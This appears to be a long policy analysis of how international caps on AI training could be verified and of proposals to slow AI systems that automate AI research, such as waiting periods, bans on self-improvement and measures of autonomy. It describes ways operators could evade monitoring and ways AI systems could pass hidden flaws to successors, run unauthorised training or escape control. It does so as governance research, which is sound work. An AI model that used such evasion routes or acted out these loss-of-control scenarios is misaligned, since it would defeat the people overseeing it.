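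Power use is much less helpful for detecting small clusters. A thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large factory or hospital might use, and 16 draw about 22 kilowatts. More efficient chips would make sites easier to hide, which is one reason the draft would restrict research into such chips.

Satellite images also cannot show whether a site is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Governments could use the images to find sites missing from a register, but would need access to the sites to enforce the cap.

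### Inspectors on site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical checks were not yet feasible but that on-site inspections could often replace them. Governments already use on-site monitoring in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras.

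MIRI's draft would use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would have to declare what their chips were running, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the operator. It could be expensive for companies with millions of customers, since a fault in the monitoring equipment might shut down a legal business.

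Inspectors could also require slow connections between the chips. With 2025 methods, a site with slow connections can serve customers but is poorly suited to training. A regulator could do this with existing equipment, and it would prevent a breach instead of detecting one afterwards. But it works only as long as training needs fast connections. It is also less effective against reinforcement learning, which can spend most of its computation generating attempts at tasks, much as a model does when answering customers.

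The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. During the wait, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Challenge inspections are better at discouraging secret construction than at interrupting a run, because 100,000 chips could perform about 4×10^24 FLOP in 24 hours, roughly what MIRI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1.

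The United States or China could also block an inspection of its own territory, because the governing council would have to approve each inspection and acts only by consensus. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to compensate for this, and it gives both governments all the information the technical body collects.

### Records of what the chips computed

Shavit's design would let inspectors check past training without seeing a company's data or models. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The company would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the company to match each fingerprint to a transcript. The two sides would then use a secure procedure to verify that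 training according to the transcript would produce those parameters. A fingerprint without a valid transcript would be evidence of a hidden run.

Inspectors could catch a large run by examining a small sample of a company's chips. If 1 per cent of the chips had taken part and each still held a fingerprint from the run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent had taken part, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

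Even very fast runs would leave traces. If each chip saved one fingerprint a day at a random time, nearly a quarter of the chips in a six-hour run would save one during the run. But inspectors would find those traces only afterwards. Shavit wanted to detect illegal runs from the past few months, which may be soon enough to punish a company but too late to stop it from getting the model. He also assumed that a developer will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, so his design offers no protection against a government that openly breaks the rules.

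In 2023 Shavit presented this as a plan with unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and nobody had a sufficiently reliable way to check the transcripts. Progress since then has mostly been on separate parts of the problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes three papers from a workshop in July:

- Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a program that recognises training from measurements such as a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data on the chip. They also describe how to build versions that detect disguised training.
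- Naci Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would record, in encrypted form, everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later check whether the operator had declared it truthfully.
- In a separate paper, Cankaya showed that inspectors can reproduce a running model's output exactly if they know how the operator set up its hardware and software. Previously they might have had to accept an approximate match, which would leave room to hide other work.

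The first of these comes closest to the continuous monitoring that a low cap needs, because it could raise an alarm during a run. It is still at the research stage, and a company trying to avoid detection is a much harder test than ordinary workloads. Exact reproduction checks the use of finished models. It could show that chips declared to be serving customers had done that work, but would not by itself reveal training on chips the operator had not declared.

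Combining methods would make cheating harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), some built into the chips, some placed elsewhere in the data centre and some reliant on people. A company that tampered with its chips' records might still have to explain readings from a power sensor, and an employee might report the tampering.

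### Limits built into the chips

A chip could also enforce a limit directly. MIRI's draft allows for mechanisms that let the coalition switch chips off remotely if it cannot confirm that their owner is complying. Chips could also require a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that future hardware licences might detect unauthorised software for running models, which would matter if governments restricted the use of AI as well as its training.

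Strong versions of these mechanisms do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop protections that could withstand a capable state trying to avoid getting caught. Weaker protections might be ready within months. As of late 2025, the team knew of no significant progress. Once the protections were developed, manufacturers would have to produce new chips or modify old ones, which the team thinks could take one or two years if governments already knew where the old chips were.

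Current chips have some security features that a software update could use to report the chips' location. However, owners can refuse the update, and a determined government could probably defeat it. Built-in limits would also create a danger, because anyone who gained control of a remote off-switch could shut down a rival's data centres, including those that hospitals and banks rely on.

The Chip Security Act would do little to speed up the development of such limits. The mechanism it requires only has to show whether someone has diverted a chip, and on-site audits could meet that requirement without any change to the hardware.

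### Dispersed training and secret projects

All these checks are easiest when training happens on many chips in one place, but new methods are making it more practical to spread training across several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training that a developer spreads over several clusters from training that uses computing power contributed by volunteers. Both become more practical as researchers reduce how much data the chips must exchange. Kryś and colleagues warn that such runs would be harder to detect and shut down, and that developers could divide their computing power to stay below regulatory thresholds.

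MIRI's draft already forbade combining small clusters to avoid monitoring, but the MIRI team came to think that the rule would be hard to enforce, so it added the memory limit. The team estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on dispersed chips. It also expects that an operation of that size would need too many technicians to stay secret.

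In another of the July workshop papers, Rahman's simulations suggest that dispersed clusters, each too small to require monitoring, could train models above every existing or proposed threshold. At 10^26 FLOP the hardware would cost billions of dollars, which he considers unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build frontier AI. The results extrapolate from smaller experiments, so the true cost could be quite different. Exceeding a lower threshold would cost less, so dispersed training is a more serious problem for a cap of 10^24 FLOP than for the 10^26 threshold in current American laws. The draft would also restrict research into these training methods.

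A government that wanted to cheat would have further advantages, because it controls its own police and customs records and could leave a site off the register. The coalition would then have to rely on foreign intelligence and on people inside the project. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret AI facilities run by states probably did not exist yet, but that governments might start building them as they realised the stakes. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres. Governments might refuse to join without that exception, but the exception would weaken monitoring in the places best suited to a secret run.

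Whistleblowers may be the most practical defence, because protecting them requires no new technology and even a small secret project needs staff. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation and offer informants and their families asylum. It does not offer rewards, because some governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. The United States may offer rewards for reporting chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information led to, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

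Enforcement becomes much harder once an illegal run has finished. Shavit notes that people can copy a model's parameters without leaving a trace and run the model on consumer hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A regulator can fine the developer and seize its chips but cannot be sure of recovering every copy. Cankaya's recording device could make it harder to take a finished model out of the building undetected, but it would have to be in place before the run began.

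### Sanctions and their credibility

MIRI's draft leaves each country to punish companies that break the training limits. A fine would have to be very large to deter them, since a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars and the model could be worth far more. Confiscating the hardware would be a stronger deterrent. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s would cost around $3 billion. A company that owned that many would have little reason to risk them for one illegal model, unless it expected the model to give it a decisive lead.

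The draft sets short deadlines for disputes between countries. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, 100,000 chips could still perform about 2×10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. If the governing council found a breach, it could demand further monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, and could call for economic sanctions.

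The draft's final step is "Protective Actions", which include sabotage through hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, governments would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that used force would have to state publicly what its target was and under what conditions it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

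Scher and colleagues cite the case of Iran, where the United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites in June 2025 and had earlier reportedly hacked uranium centrifuges. These attacks suggest that states will sometimes use force to stop a technology they fear, at least against a country without nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so neither government would find the threat very believable. Milder penalties may not be enough either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

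The consensus rule further weakens the threat against the two leading members. Either could block a formal finding against itself, leaving the other to act alone on evidence that third countries might not accept. Monitoring equipment whose design both sides had inspected would help, because the accused government would find it harder to dismiss the results. Penalties would also be more credible if they did little harm to the country imposing them. Scher and colleagues mention several such options that they left out of the draft. Each government could have the power to shut down the other's large clusters permanently, or countries could place important data centres in a third state, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement.

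Chips could also need regular approval from several governments to keep working. This would be the easiest threat to carry out, because a government could shut the chips down by declining to renew its approval. But the hardware would take years to develop and install, and the penalty would not affect older chips that had never been monitored.

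## Proposals to limit AI systems that write the code for new AI

Sensors and inspectors may detect that a data centre is training a model, but not whether a person or an AI system designed the training run. Limiting autonomous code writing therefore requires a separate rule about how companies do their research. Some of the main proposals would require human approval before an AI system improves itself or builds another. Others would ban self-improving systems, make developers wait before using a new model for research, or limit how capable models may become. None caps the share of code that AI systems may write or how autonomously they may write it.

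A cap on the share of code that AI may write would come late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. If AI tools account for the whole increase, they write about seven-eighths of the code, so even a cap of 80 per cent would force the company to write more by hand or ship less. The share is also a poor guide to who is in control, since a person may choose every experiment while an agent writes all the code, and an agent may redirect a whole training run by changing one line.

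### From automated research to loss of control

The first claim in the case for these rules is that AI systems will soon be able to do nearly all the work of AI research. They already do much of the programming, but there is less evidence that they can judge which ideas are worth testing. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a Noahpinion article by the think tank Institute for Progress, cites a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the researchers. However, Anthropic was testing its own models against only two people, on a single problem where it could score progress.

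Many parts of research are harder to score. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, distinguishes two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which another experiment can check. The second is judging whether a better test score makes a model more useful, which depends on its real-world performance. In his simulation, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate. This 20-month difference depends on an assumption about relative rates that nobody has been able to test.

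Automated research would also have to make progress much faster. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* attributes about half of recent AI progress to better software rather than more computing power, and suggests that full automation might make software progress ten times as fast. This might not happen, because new ideas may get harder to find, retraining a model from scratch takes time, and experiments need chips. A company that replaced a thousand researchers with a million copies of a model would not have a thousand times as many chips for their experiments. The speaker thinks none of these bottlenecks is decisive, but the tenfold figure is a guess.

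The acceleration so far is smaller. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but the estimate has a range of 1.3 to 3 times and covers only well-specified tasks, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. The blogger, who uses coding agents daily, avoided the newest Claude model for most of that year because the older ones worked better. One customer's experience proves little, but models can improve faster on well-defined tasks than on the work people want done.

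Fast progress becomes dangerous if people's understanding and control of AI systems fail to keep up. A model with a hidden flaw might pass it on to its successor by choosing the training data, writing the tests and interpreting the results. If new models arrived every few weeks, people would have little time to notice the flaw. Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have already become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

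Automation could speed up safety research too, as the experiment with the two human researchers suggests. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks AI monitors could help people stay in control if trustworthy models keep ahead of untrustworthy ones, but he does not expect this on the current path. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, points out that Barak's plan would need a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. The proposals in this section try to supply that kind of limit.

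People disagree most about how soon a loss of control could become a catastrophe. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Cotra suspects in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that many people who worry less also expect human-level AI soon, but think it will transform the physical world slowly. If they are right, people would have years to notice problems and respond. Slow physical change is less reassuring when the threat is hacking, which needs no new factories. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make the risk very small.

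A sceptic who gave each of these four claims a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all four at 24 per cent. At those odds, the sceptic could reasonably doubt the conclusion and still want some protection in case it is true. The proposals try to make different claims false. A ban on self-improving systems would prevent full automation, while a waiting period would allow it but give people more time to keep up.

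### Human approval

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, issued a statement on "red lines" for AI after a meeting in Beijing. Under one of them, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The limit also covers building new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

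The wording is stricter than it may look. The scientists wanted systems to be unable to improve themselves without approval, so a developer would have to prevent its agents from starting training runs without approval, not just instruct them not to. People must also assist, so a signature alone would not be enough. But the statement does not specify what a person must know before approving. An agent might run a thousand small experiments in a week, and a manager who has to approve each one will soon stop reading them. If the manager approves only the final training run, AI systems may already have made every important decision.

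Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They recommend four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work.
- They should be able to detect agents inside the company that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
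- They should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
- They should protect their most important software against theft by insiders and outsiders once AI can improve that software rapidly.

These safeguards would let AI systems do as much of the research as a company wanted. The duty to understand comes closest to an autonomy limit, because a company that could no longer explain how it had trained and tested its newest model would have to slow down until it could. The duty is hard to enforce, since a team might understand every change its agents made without foreseeing how hundreds of those changes would work together. Detecting misuse is a more concrete task, and it has looked more urgent since the attack on Hugging Face.

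### Bans on superintelligence and self-improving systems

A bill from September 2026 would ban superintelligence, the feared result of AI self-improvement, whether people or AI systems wrote the code. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

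This definition includes AI that only matches people, which many researchers would call human-level AI. A developer could not escape the ban by leaving out a last, easy round of post-training. The definition might also cover some existing models. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in one domain after another, so a court would have to decide how many domains count as a broad range and how well a model must do in each. Bloomington's ordinance raised the same difficulty.

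The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means that a court would dissolve them. Sanders and Casar's summary contains no compute threshold or definition of "advanced", so a developer could not tell from it which training runs would have to stop. The text of a bill is usually more precise than a summary and may include a threshold.

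Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The article relies on CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna shared before introducing the bill, and it mentions no compute threshold. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, so it could eventually become a licensing system. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models in general. Employees who disabled kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties.

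The bill's effect would depend largely on how it defines recursive self-improvement. AI systems already help build their successors, so a broad definition would outlaw normal work at every leading company. A narrow definition might cover only development with no human involvement, which no company has achieved, and a developer could then comply by having one employee approve each new model.

Amodei sees a spectrum of ways to use AI to develop AI, in a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants a principled way to draw a line somewhere in between.

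### A waiting period between models

Amodei proposes a law to limit the speed of AI development. A developer that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The law would apply only to companies at the frontier, and they could use the new model for safety work during the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He has not named a sponsor or published the text of a bill.

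An advantage of a waiting period is that nobody needs to measure how autonomous an agent is. A regulator would need to know when the developer finished a model and what the developer had used it for since. Agents could write all of a company's code if they ran on a model whose waiting period had ended.

Other definitions would become more important. The law would have to say when a model is finished, because developers can keep training a model for months and save many copies along the way. It would also have to define "significantly greater". If the threshold were too high, a company could make ten small improvements in a row, each below it, and never have to wait.

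Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait on 30 November as an experiment. The wait applies to each model that advances the frontier and covers research aimed at making future models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

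Anthropic's rule exempts work on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), security and other safety research. This gives safety researchers a 14-day head start with the company's best model. But safety work often makes models more capable. Alignment training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at programming. A tool that catches models cheating on their training tasks makes reinforcement learning both safer and more effective. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt and has not said that anyone checks whether it keeps to the 14 days.

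### How much time a wait would buy

Suppose a company needs b days to build each new model with the help of the previous one, and must wait w days before that help can begin. If all research stopped during the wait, each cycle would become longer by a factor of

(b + w) ÷ b

When a model takes 120 days to build, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 1.12 times as long and a 90-day wait makes it 1.75 times as long. If automation cut the building time to 20 days, the same waits would make the cycle 1.7 and 5.5 times as long. The rule would therefore slow development by a larger factor as building times fell. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four cycles a year, however fast its AI systems worked.

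Häggström makes a similar calculation to show how little Anthropic's 14-day waits would achieve. If six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody could stop, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Waits of 90 days would add 540 days, or about a year and a half.

Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the wait. In practice, researchers would carry on with the older models. Suppose each model does research at 80 per cent of the speed of its successor. During a 90-day wait, the older model would do what the new one could have done in 72 days. If the new model needed 120 days for the whole job, it would have 48 days of work left when the wait ended, and the cycle would take 138 days instead of 210. In general, if the older model works at a fraction s of the new model's speed, the cycle becomes longer by a factor of

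1 + (1 − s) × w ÷ b

The formula holds as long as the company cannot finish the next model before the wait is over. If building a model takes 20 days and the wait is 60 or 90 days, the company would finish models faster than it could start using them, and would have to do its research with models two or three generations old. The last column of the table accounts for this.

| Days to build a model (b) | Wait in days (w) | Cycle length if research stops | Cycle length if older models carry on |
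|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 14 | 1.12 times | 1.02 times |
| 120 | 60 | 1.5 times | 1.10 times |
| 120 | 90 | 1.75 times | 1.15 times |
| 20 | 14 | 1.7 times | 1.14 times |
| 20 | 60 | 4 times | 1.54 times |
| 20 | 90 | 5.5 times | 1.76 times |

The building time in the table is constant only if each model is harder to build than the last by just enough to cancel out its predecessor's extra speed. The wait still matters most when development is fast, but its effect is much weaker. With a building time of 20 days and a wait of 90 days, the company could finish about ten models a year instead of four.

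The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration. If each model did research twice as fast as the one before, a 90-day wait would lengthen a 120-day cycle by about 38 per cent instead of 15. A waiting period therefore works better against large jumps in ability than against a steady series of small ones.

More detailed simulations also give modest delays. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They say the delays are modest because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

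Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's own results, in which a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Lifland considers his assumptions generous because he assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He also stresses that the uncertainty is high. Both sets of results come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

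In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait produced a delay of 126 days, about a third of a year. At that rate, a full year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The required wait would probably be longer, because each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case. An agency could impose such a wait under Amodei's proposal. Lifland thinks even that would be too little, because making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

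The timing of the delay also affects its value. Most of the delay would come when models were improving fastest, and researchers would then have the most worrying systems to study. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that models were still too weak for this. A four-month delay late in the process may therefore be more useful than one now, provided that companies use the time for safety research and people still control the systems they are studying.

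### Limits on research resources and capability

A government could also restrict automated research through the computing power it uses. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the total compute used for research and development, and a progressive tax on use below the cap. An additional cap on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The hard limits are meant for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misaligned AI or catastrophic misuse, and the tax is meant for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt.

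A cap on research compute would restrict research by both AI agents and humans. A company could run more agents only by leaving less computing power for their experiments, so the regulator would not have to decide how autonomous the agents were. Inspectors would still have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used for customer service.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed a threshold that would shift resources away from risky research. In principle this could do more than a waiting period, which postpones capabilities research without reducing it. Anthropic has made such a shift voluntarily, moving dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than a hundred others will follow, including some who lead its capabilities work, according to Diario TI. Moving people has less effect as AI takes over more of the research, because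 a company could replace a transferred researcher with more copies of a model. A rule would therefore have to cover computing power as well as staff.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Under the last of his five principles for legislation, the government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. He gives no values for the thresholds. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block models but favours caps on research compute. He expects decisions about individual models to rest on disputed judgements, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

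OpenAI also called for capability limits on 30 November. It wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise the limits as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. Sanders and Casar would start their ban where AI matches people, whereas OpenAI would let AI surpass people by an amount that society would have to decide. OpenAI's chief executive called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post on X that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

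Under OpenAI's proposal, AI systems could write all the code for their successors as long as the results stayed within the limit. Before going beyond the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could still monitor their models. That condition may restrict autonomous development indirectly, since a company that cannot follow what its models are doing can hardly supervise their research.

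OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Anyone with the model and a fixed set of texts can calculate it, which makes it more objective than a judgement about autonomy. It is less suitable for comparing AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time, even though those models were far less capable than people at most other work. Regulators could use perplexity to rank models, but they would need other tests to tell how far a model exceeded human ability.

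## Measuring how autonomously AI writes code

A rule that caps autonomous code writing needs a quantity that a company can report and a regulator can compare with a limit. Perplexity can help rank models, but it does not measure how much of the research behind them people did. The five main candidates are the share of code that AI writes, the level of autonomy at which it works, the length of the tasks it can complete, how much it speeds up research, and whether a person approved the work. Anthropic is a useful test case because it has published, or let others publish, figures for most of them.

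### The share of code written by AI

Coding tools can label the lines an agent wrote, so a company can calculate their share of all the lines merged (accepted) into its shared code. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026. According to Rediff, Sellitto gave about the same figure for the end of 2025, up from almost nothing in January 2025. Both figures could be right if the share barely changed in the five months between them, but nobody outside the company can check.

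The measured share of AI-written code depends heavily on what is counted. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million public commits (saved sets of changes) a week on GitHub, a site where developers keep their code. That is 4.5 per cent of public commits, but less than 1 per cent of the 275 million commits that GitHub handled each week by mid-2026. A company under a cap would similarly have to decide whether to count tests and abandoned experiments, and who counts as the author of a line that an agent drafted and a person corrected.

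A high share of AI-written code is also weak evidence of progress. Anthropic cautions that its eightfold rise in code per engineer overstates the real gain. In September 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concludes, all the economic models he considered imply that coding agents have more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic. Some of his colleagues disagree. A common textbook formula shows how much depends on the assumptions:

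research output = code^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

Here a is the weight of code in research. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises 2.8-fold if a is 0.5 but only 1.7-fold if a is 0.25. The results of Demirer and colleagues fit the lower weight, at which a 180 per cent increase in code raises output about 1.3-fold (2.8^0.25). This comparison is rough because they studied ordinary software and 180 per cent was their highest figure.

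### Levels of autonomy

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that rates its AI research and development by how independently Claude works. Claude "leads" work that reaches level AL4, at which Claude does the work under human supervision. In August Claude led 26 per cent of the work Anthropic measured. The rest was at lower levels, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

The index is better than a count of lines at capturing what worries supporters of an autonomy limit, because it can cover research tasks other than programming. It also requires much more judgement. Suppose Claude does nine routine tasks in a project and a person does the tenth, deciding what question the project should answer. Claude led 90 per cent of the tasks, but an assessor who treated the project as a single piece of work might say that the person led all of it. Anthropic acknowledges that it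 used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings may be accurate, but if a model overrated people's part in the work, the company would look further from a limit than it was.

The index has risen quickly. Sellitto put it at about zero at the beginning of 2026 and 3 per cent in March, and said that models might train the next generation without human oversight as early as 2027. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a post in which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. A straight line through the March and August figures reaches half of the work in January 2027 and all of it that December. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches half in October 2026. There are too few data points to tell which curve is right, and the last part of the work may be the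 hardest to hand over to AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do, regardless of how a company uses it. METR developed it because models master ordinary tests so quickly that no single test gives a long trend. CORE-Bench, for example, asks a model to reproduce published research from the original code and data. According to Anthropic, success rates on it went from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later.

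METR instead ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original set combined three groups of tasks. The easiest were 66 short steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest included research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to its results:

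chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

As in the scale of Ho and colleagues, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. The variable t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 3.2 hours or less. A legal limit would therefore have to specify a success rate as well as a task length.

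A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not on how long the model can work unattended. Anthropic blurs the two when it writes that METR found Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", because a person would need the 16 hours and the model may finish much sooner. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* measures unattended work directly. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users had been giving the agent less freedom than it could handle. A company could therefore let its agents work much more autonomously without any change in their time horizon.

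METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about one hour, and Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, which is at least four doublings in little over a year. At the same pace, models would pass a legal limit of 40 hours about five months later, but METR could not reliably tell when, because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to create because each one takes days or weeks of paid expert work.

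### The speed-up of research

A rule could also target the effect people fear, that AI makes AI progress much faster, but it would have to specify what gets faster. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes speeding up research labour from speeding up AI progress as a whole. The two can differ widely because faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments.

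The best evidence would come from randomised trials in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without. In February METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part in its trials because they did not want to work without AI. People who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to decline, which would make the trials underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

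Surveys are easier to run but harder to trust. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls on the chat service Slack. Users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

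METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative.

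### METR's study of Anthropic

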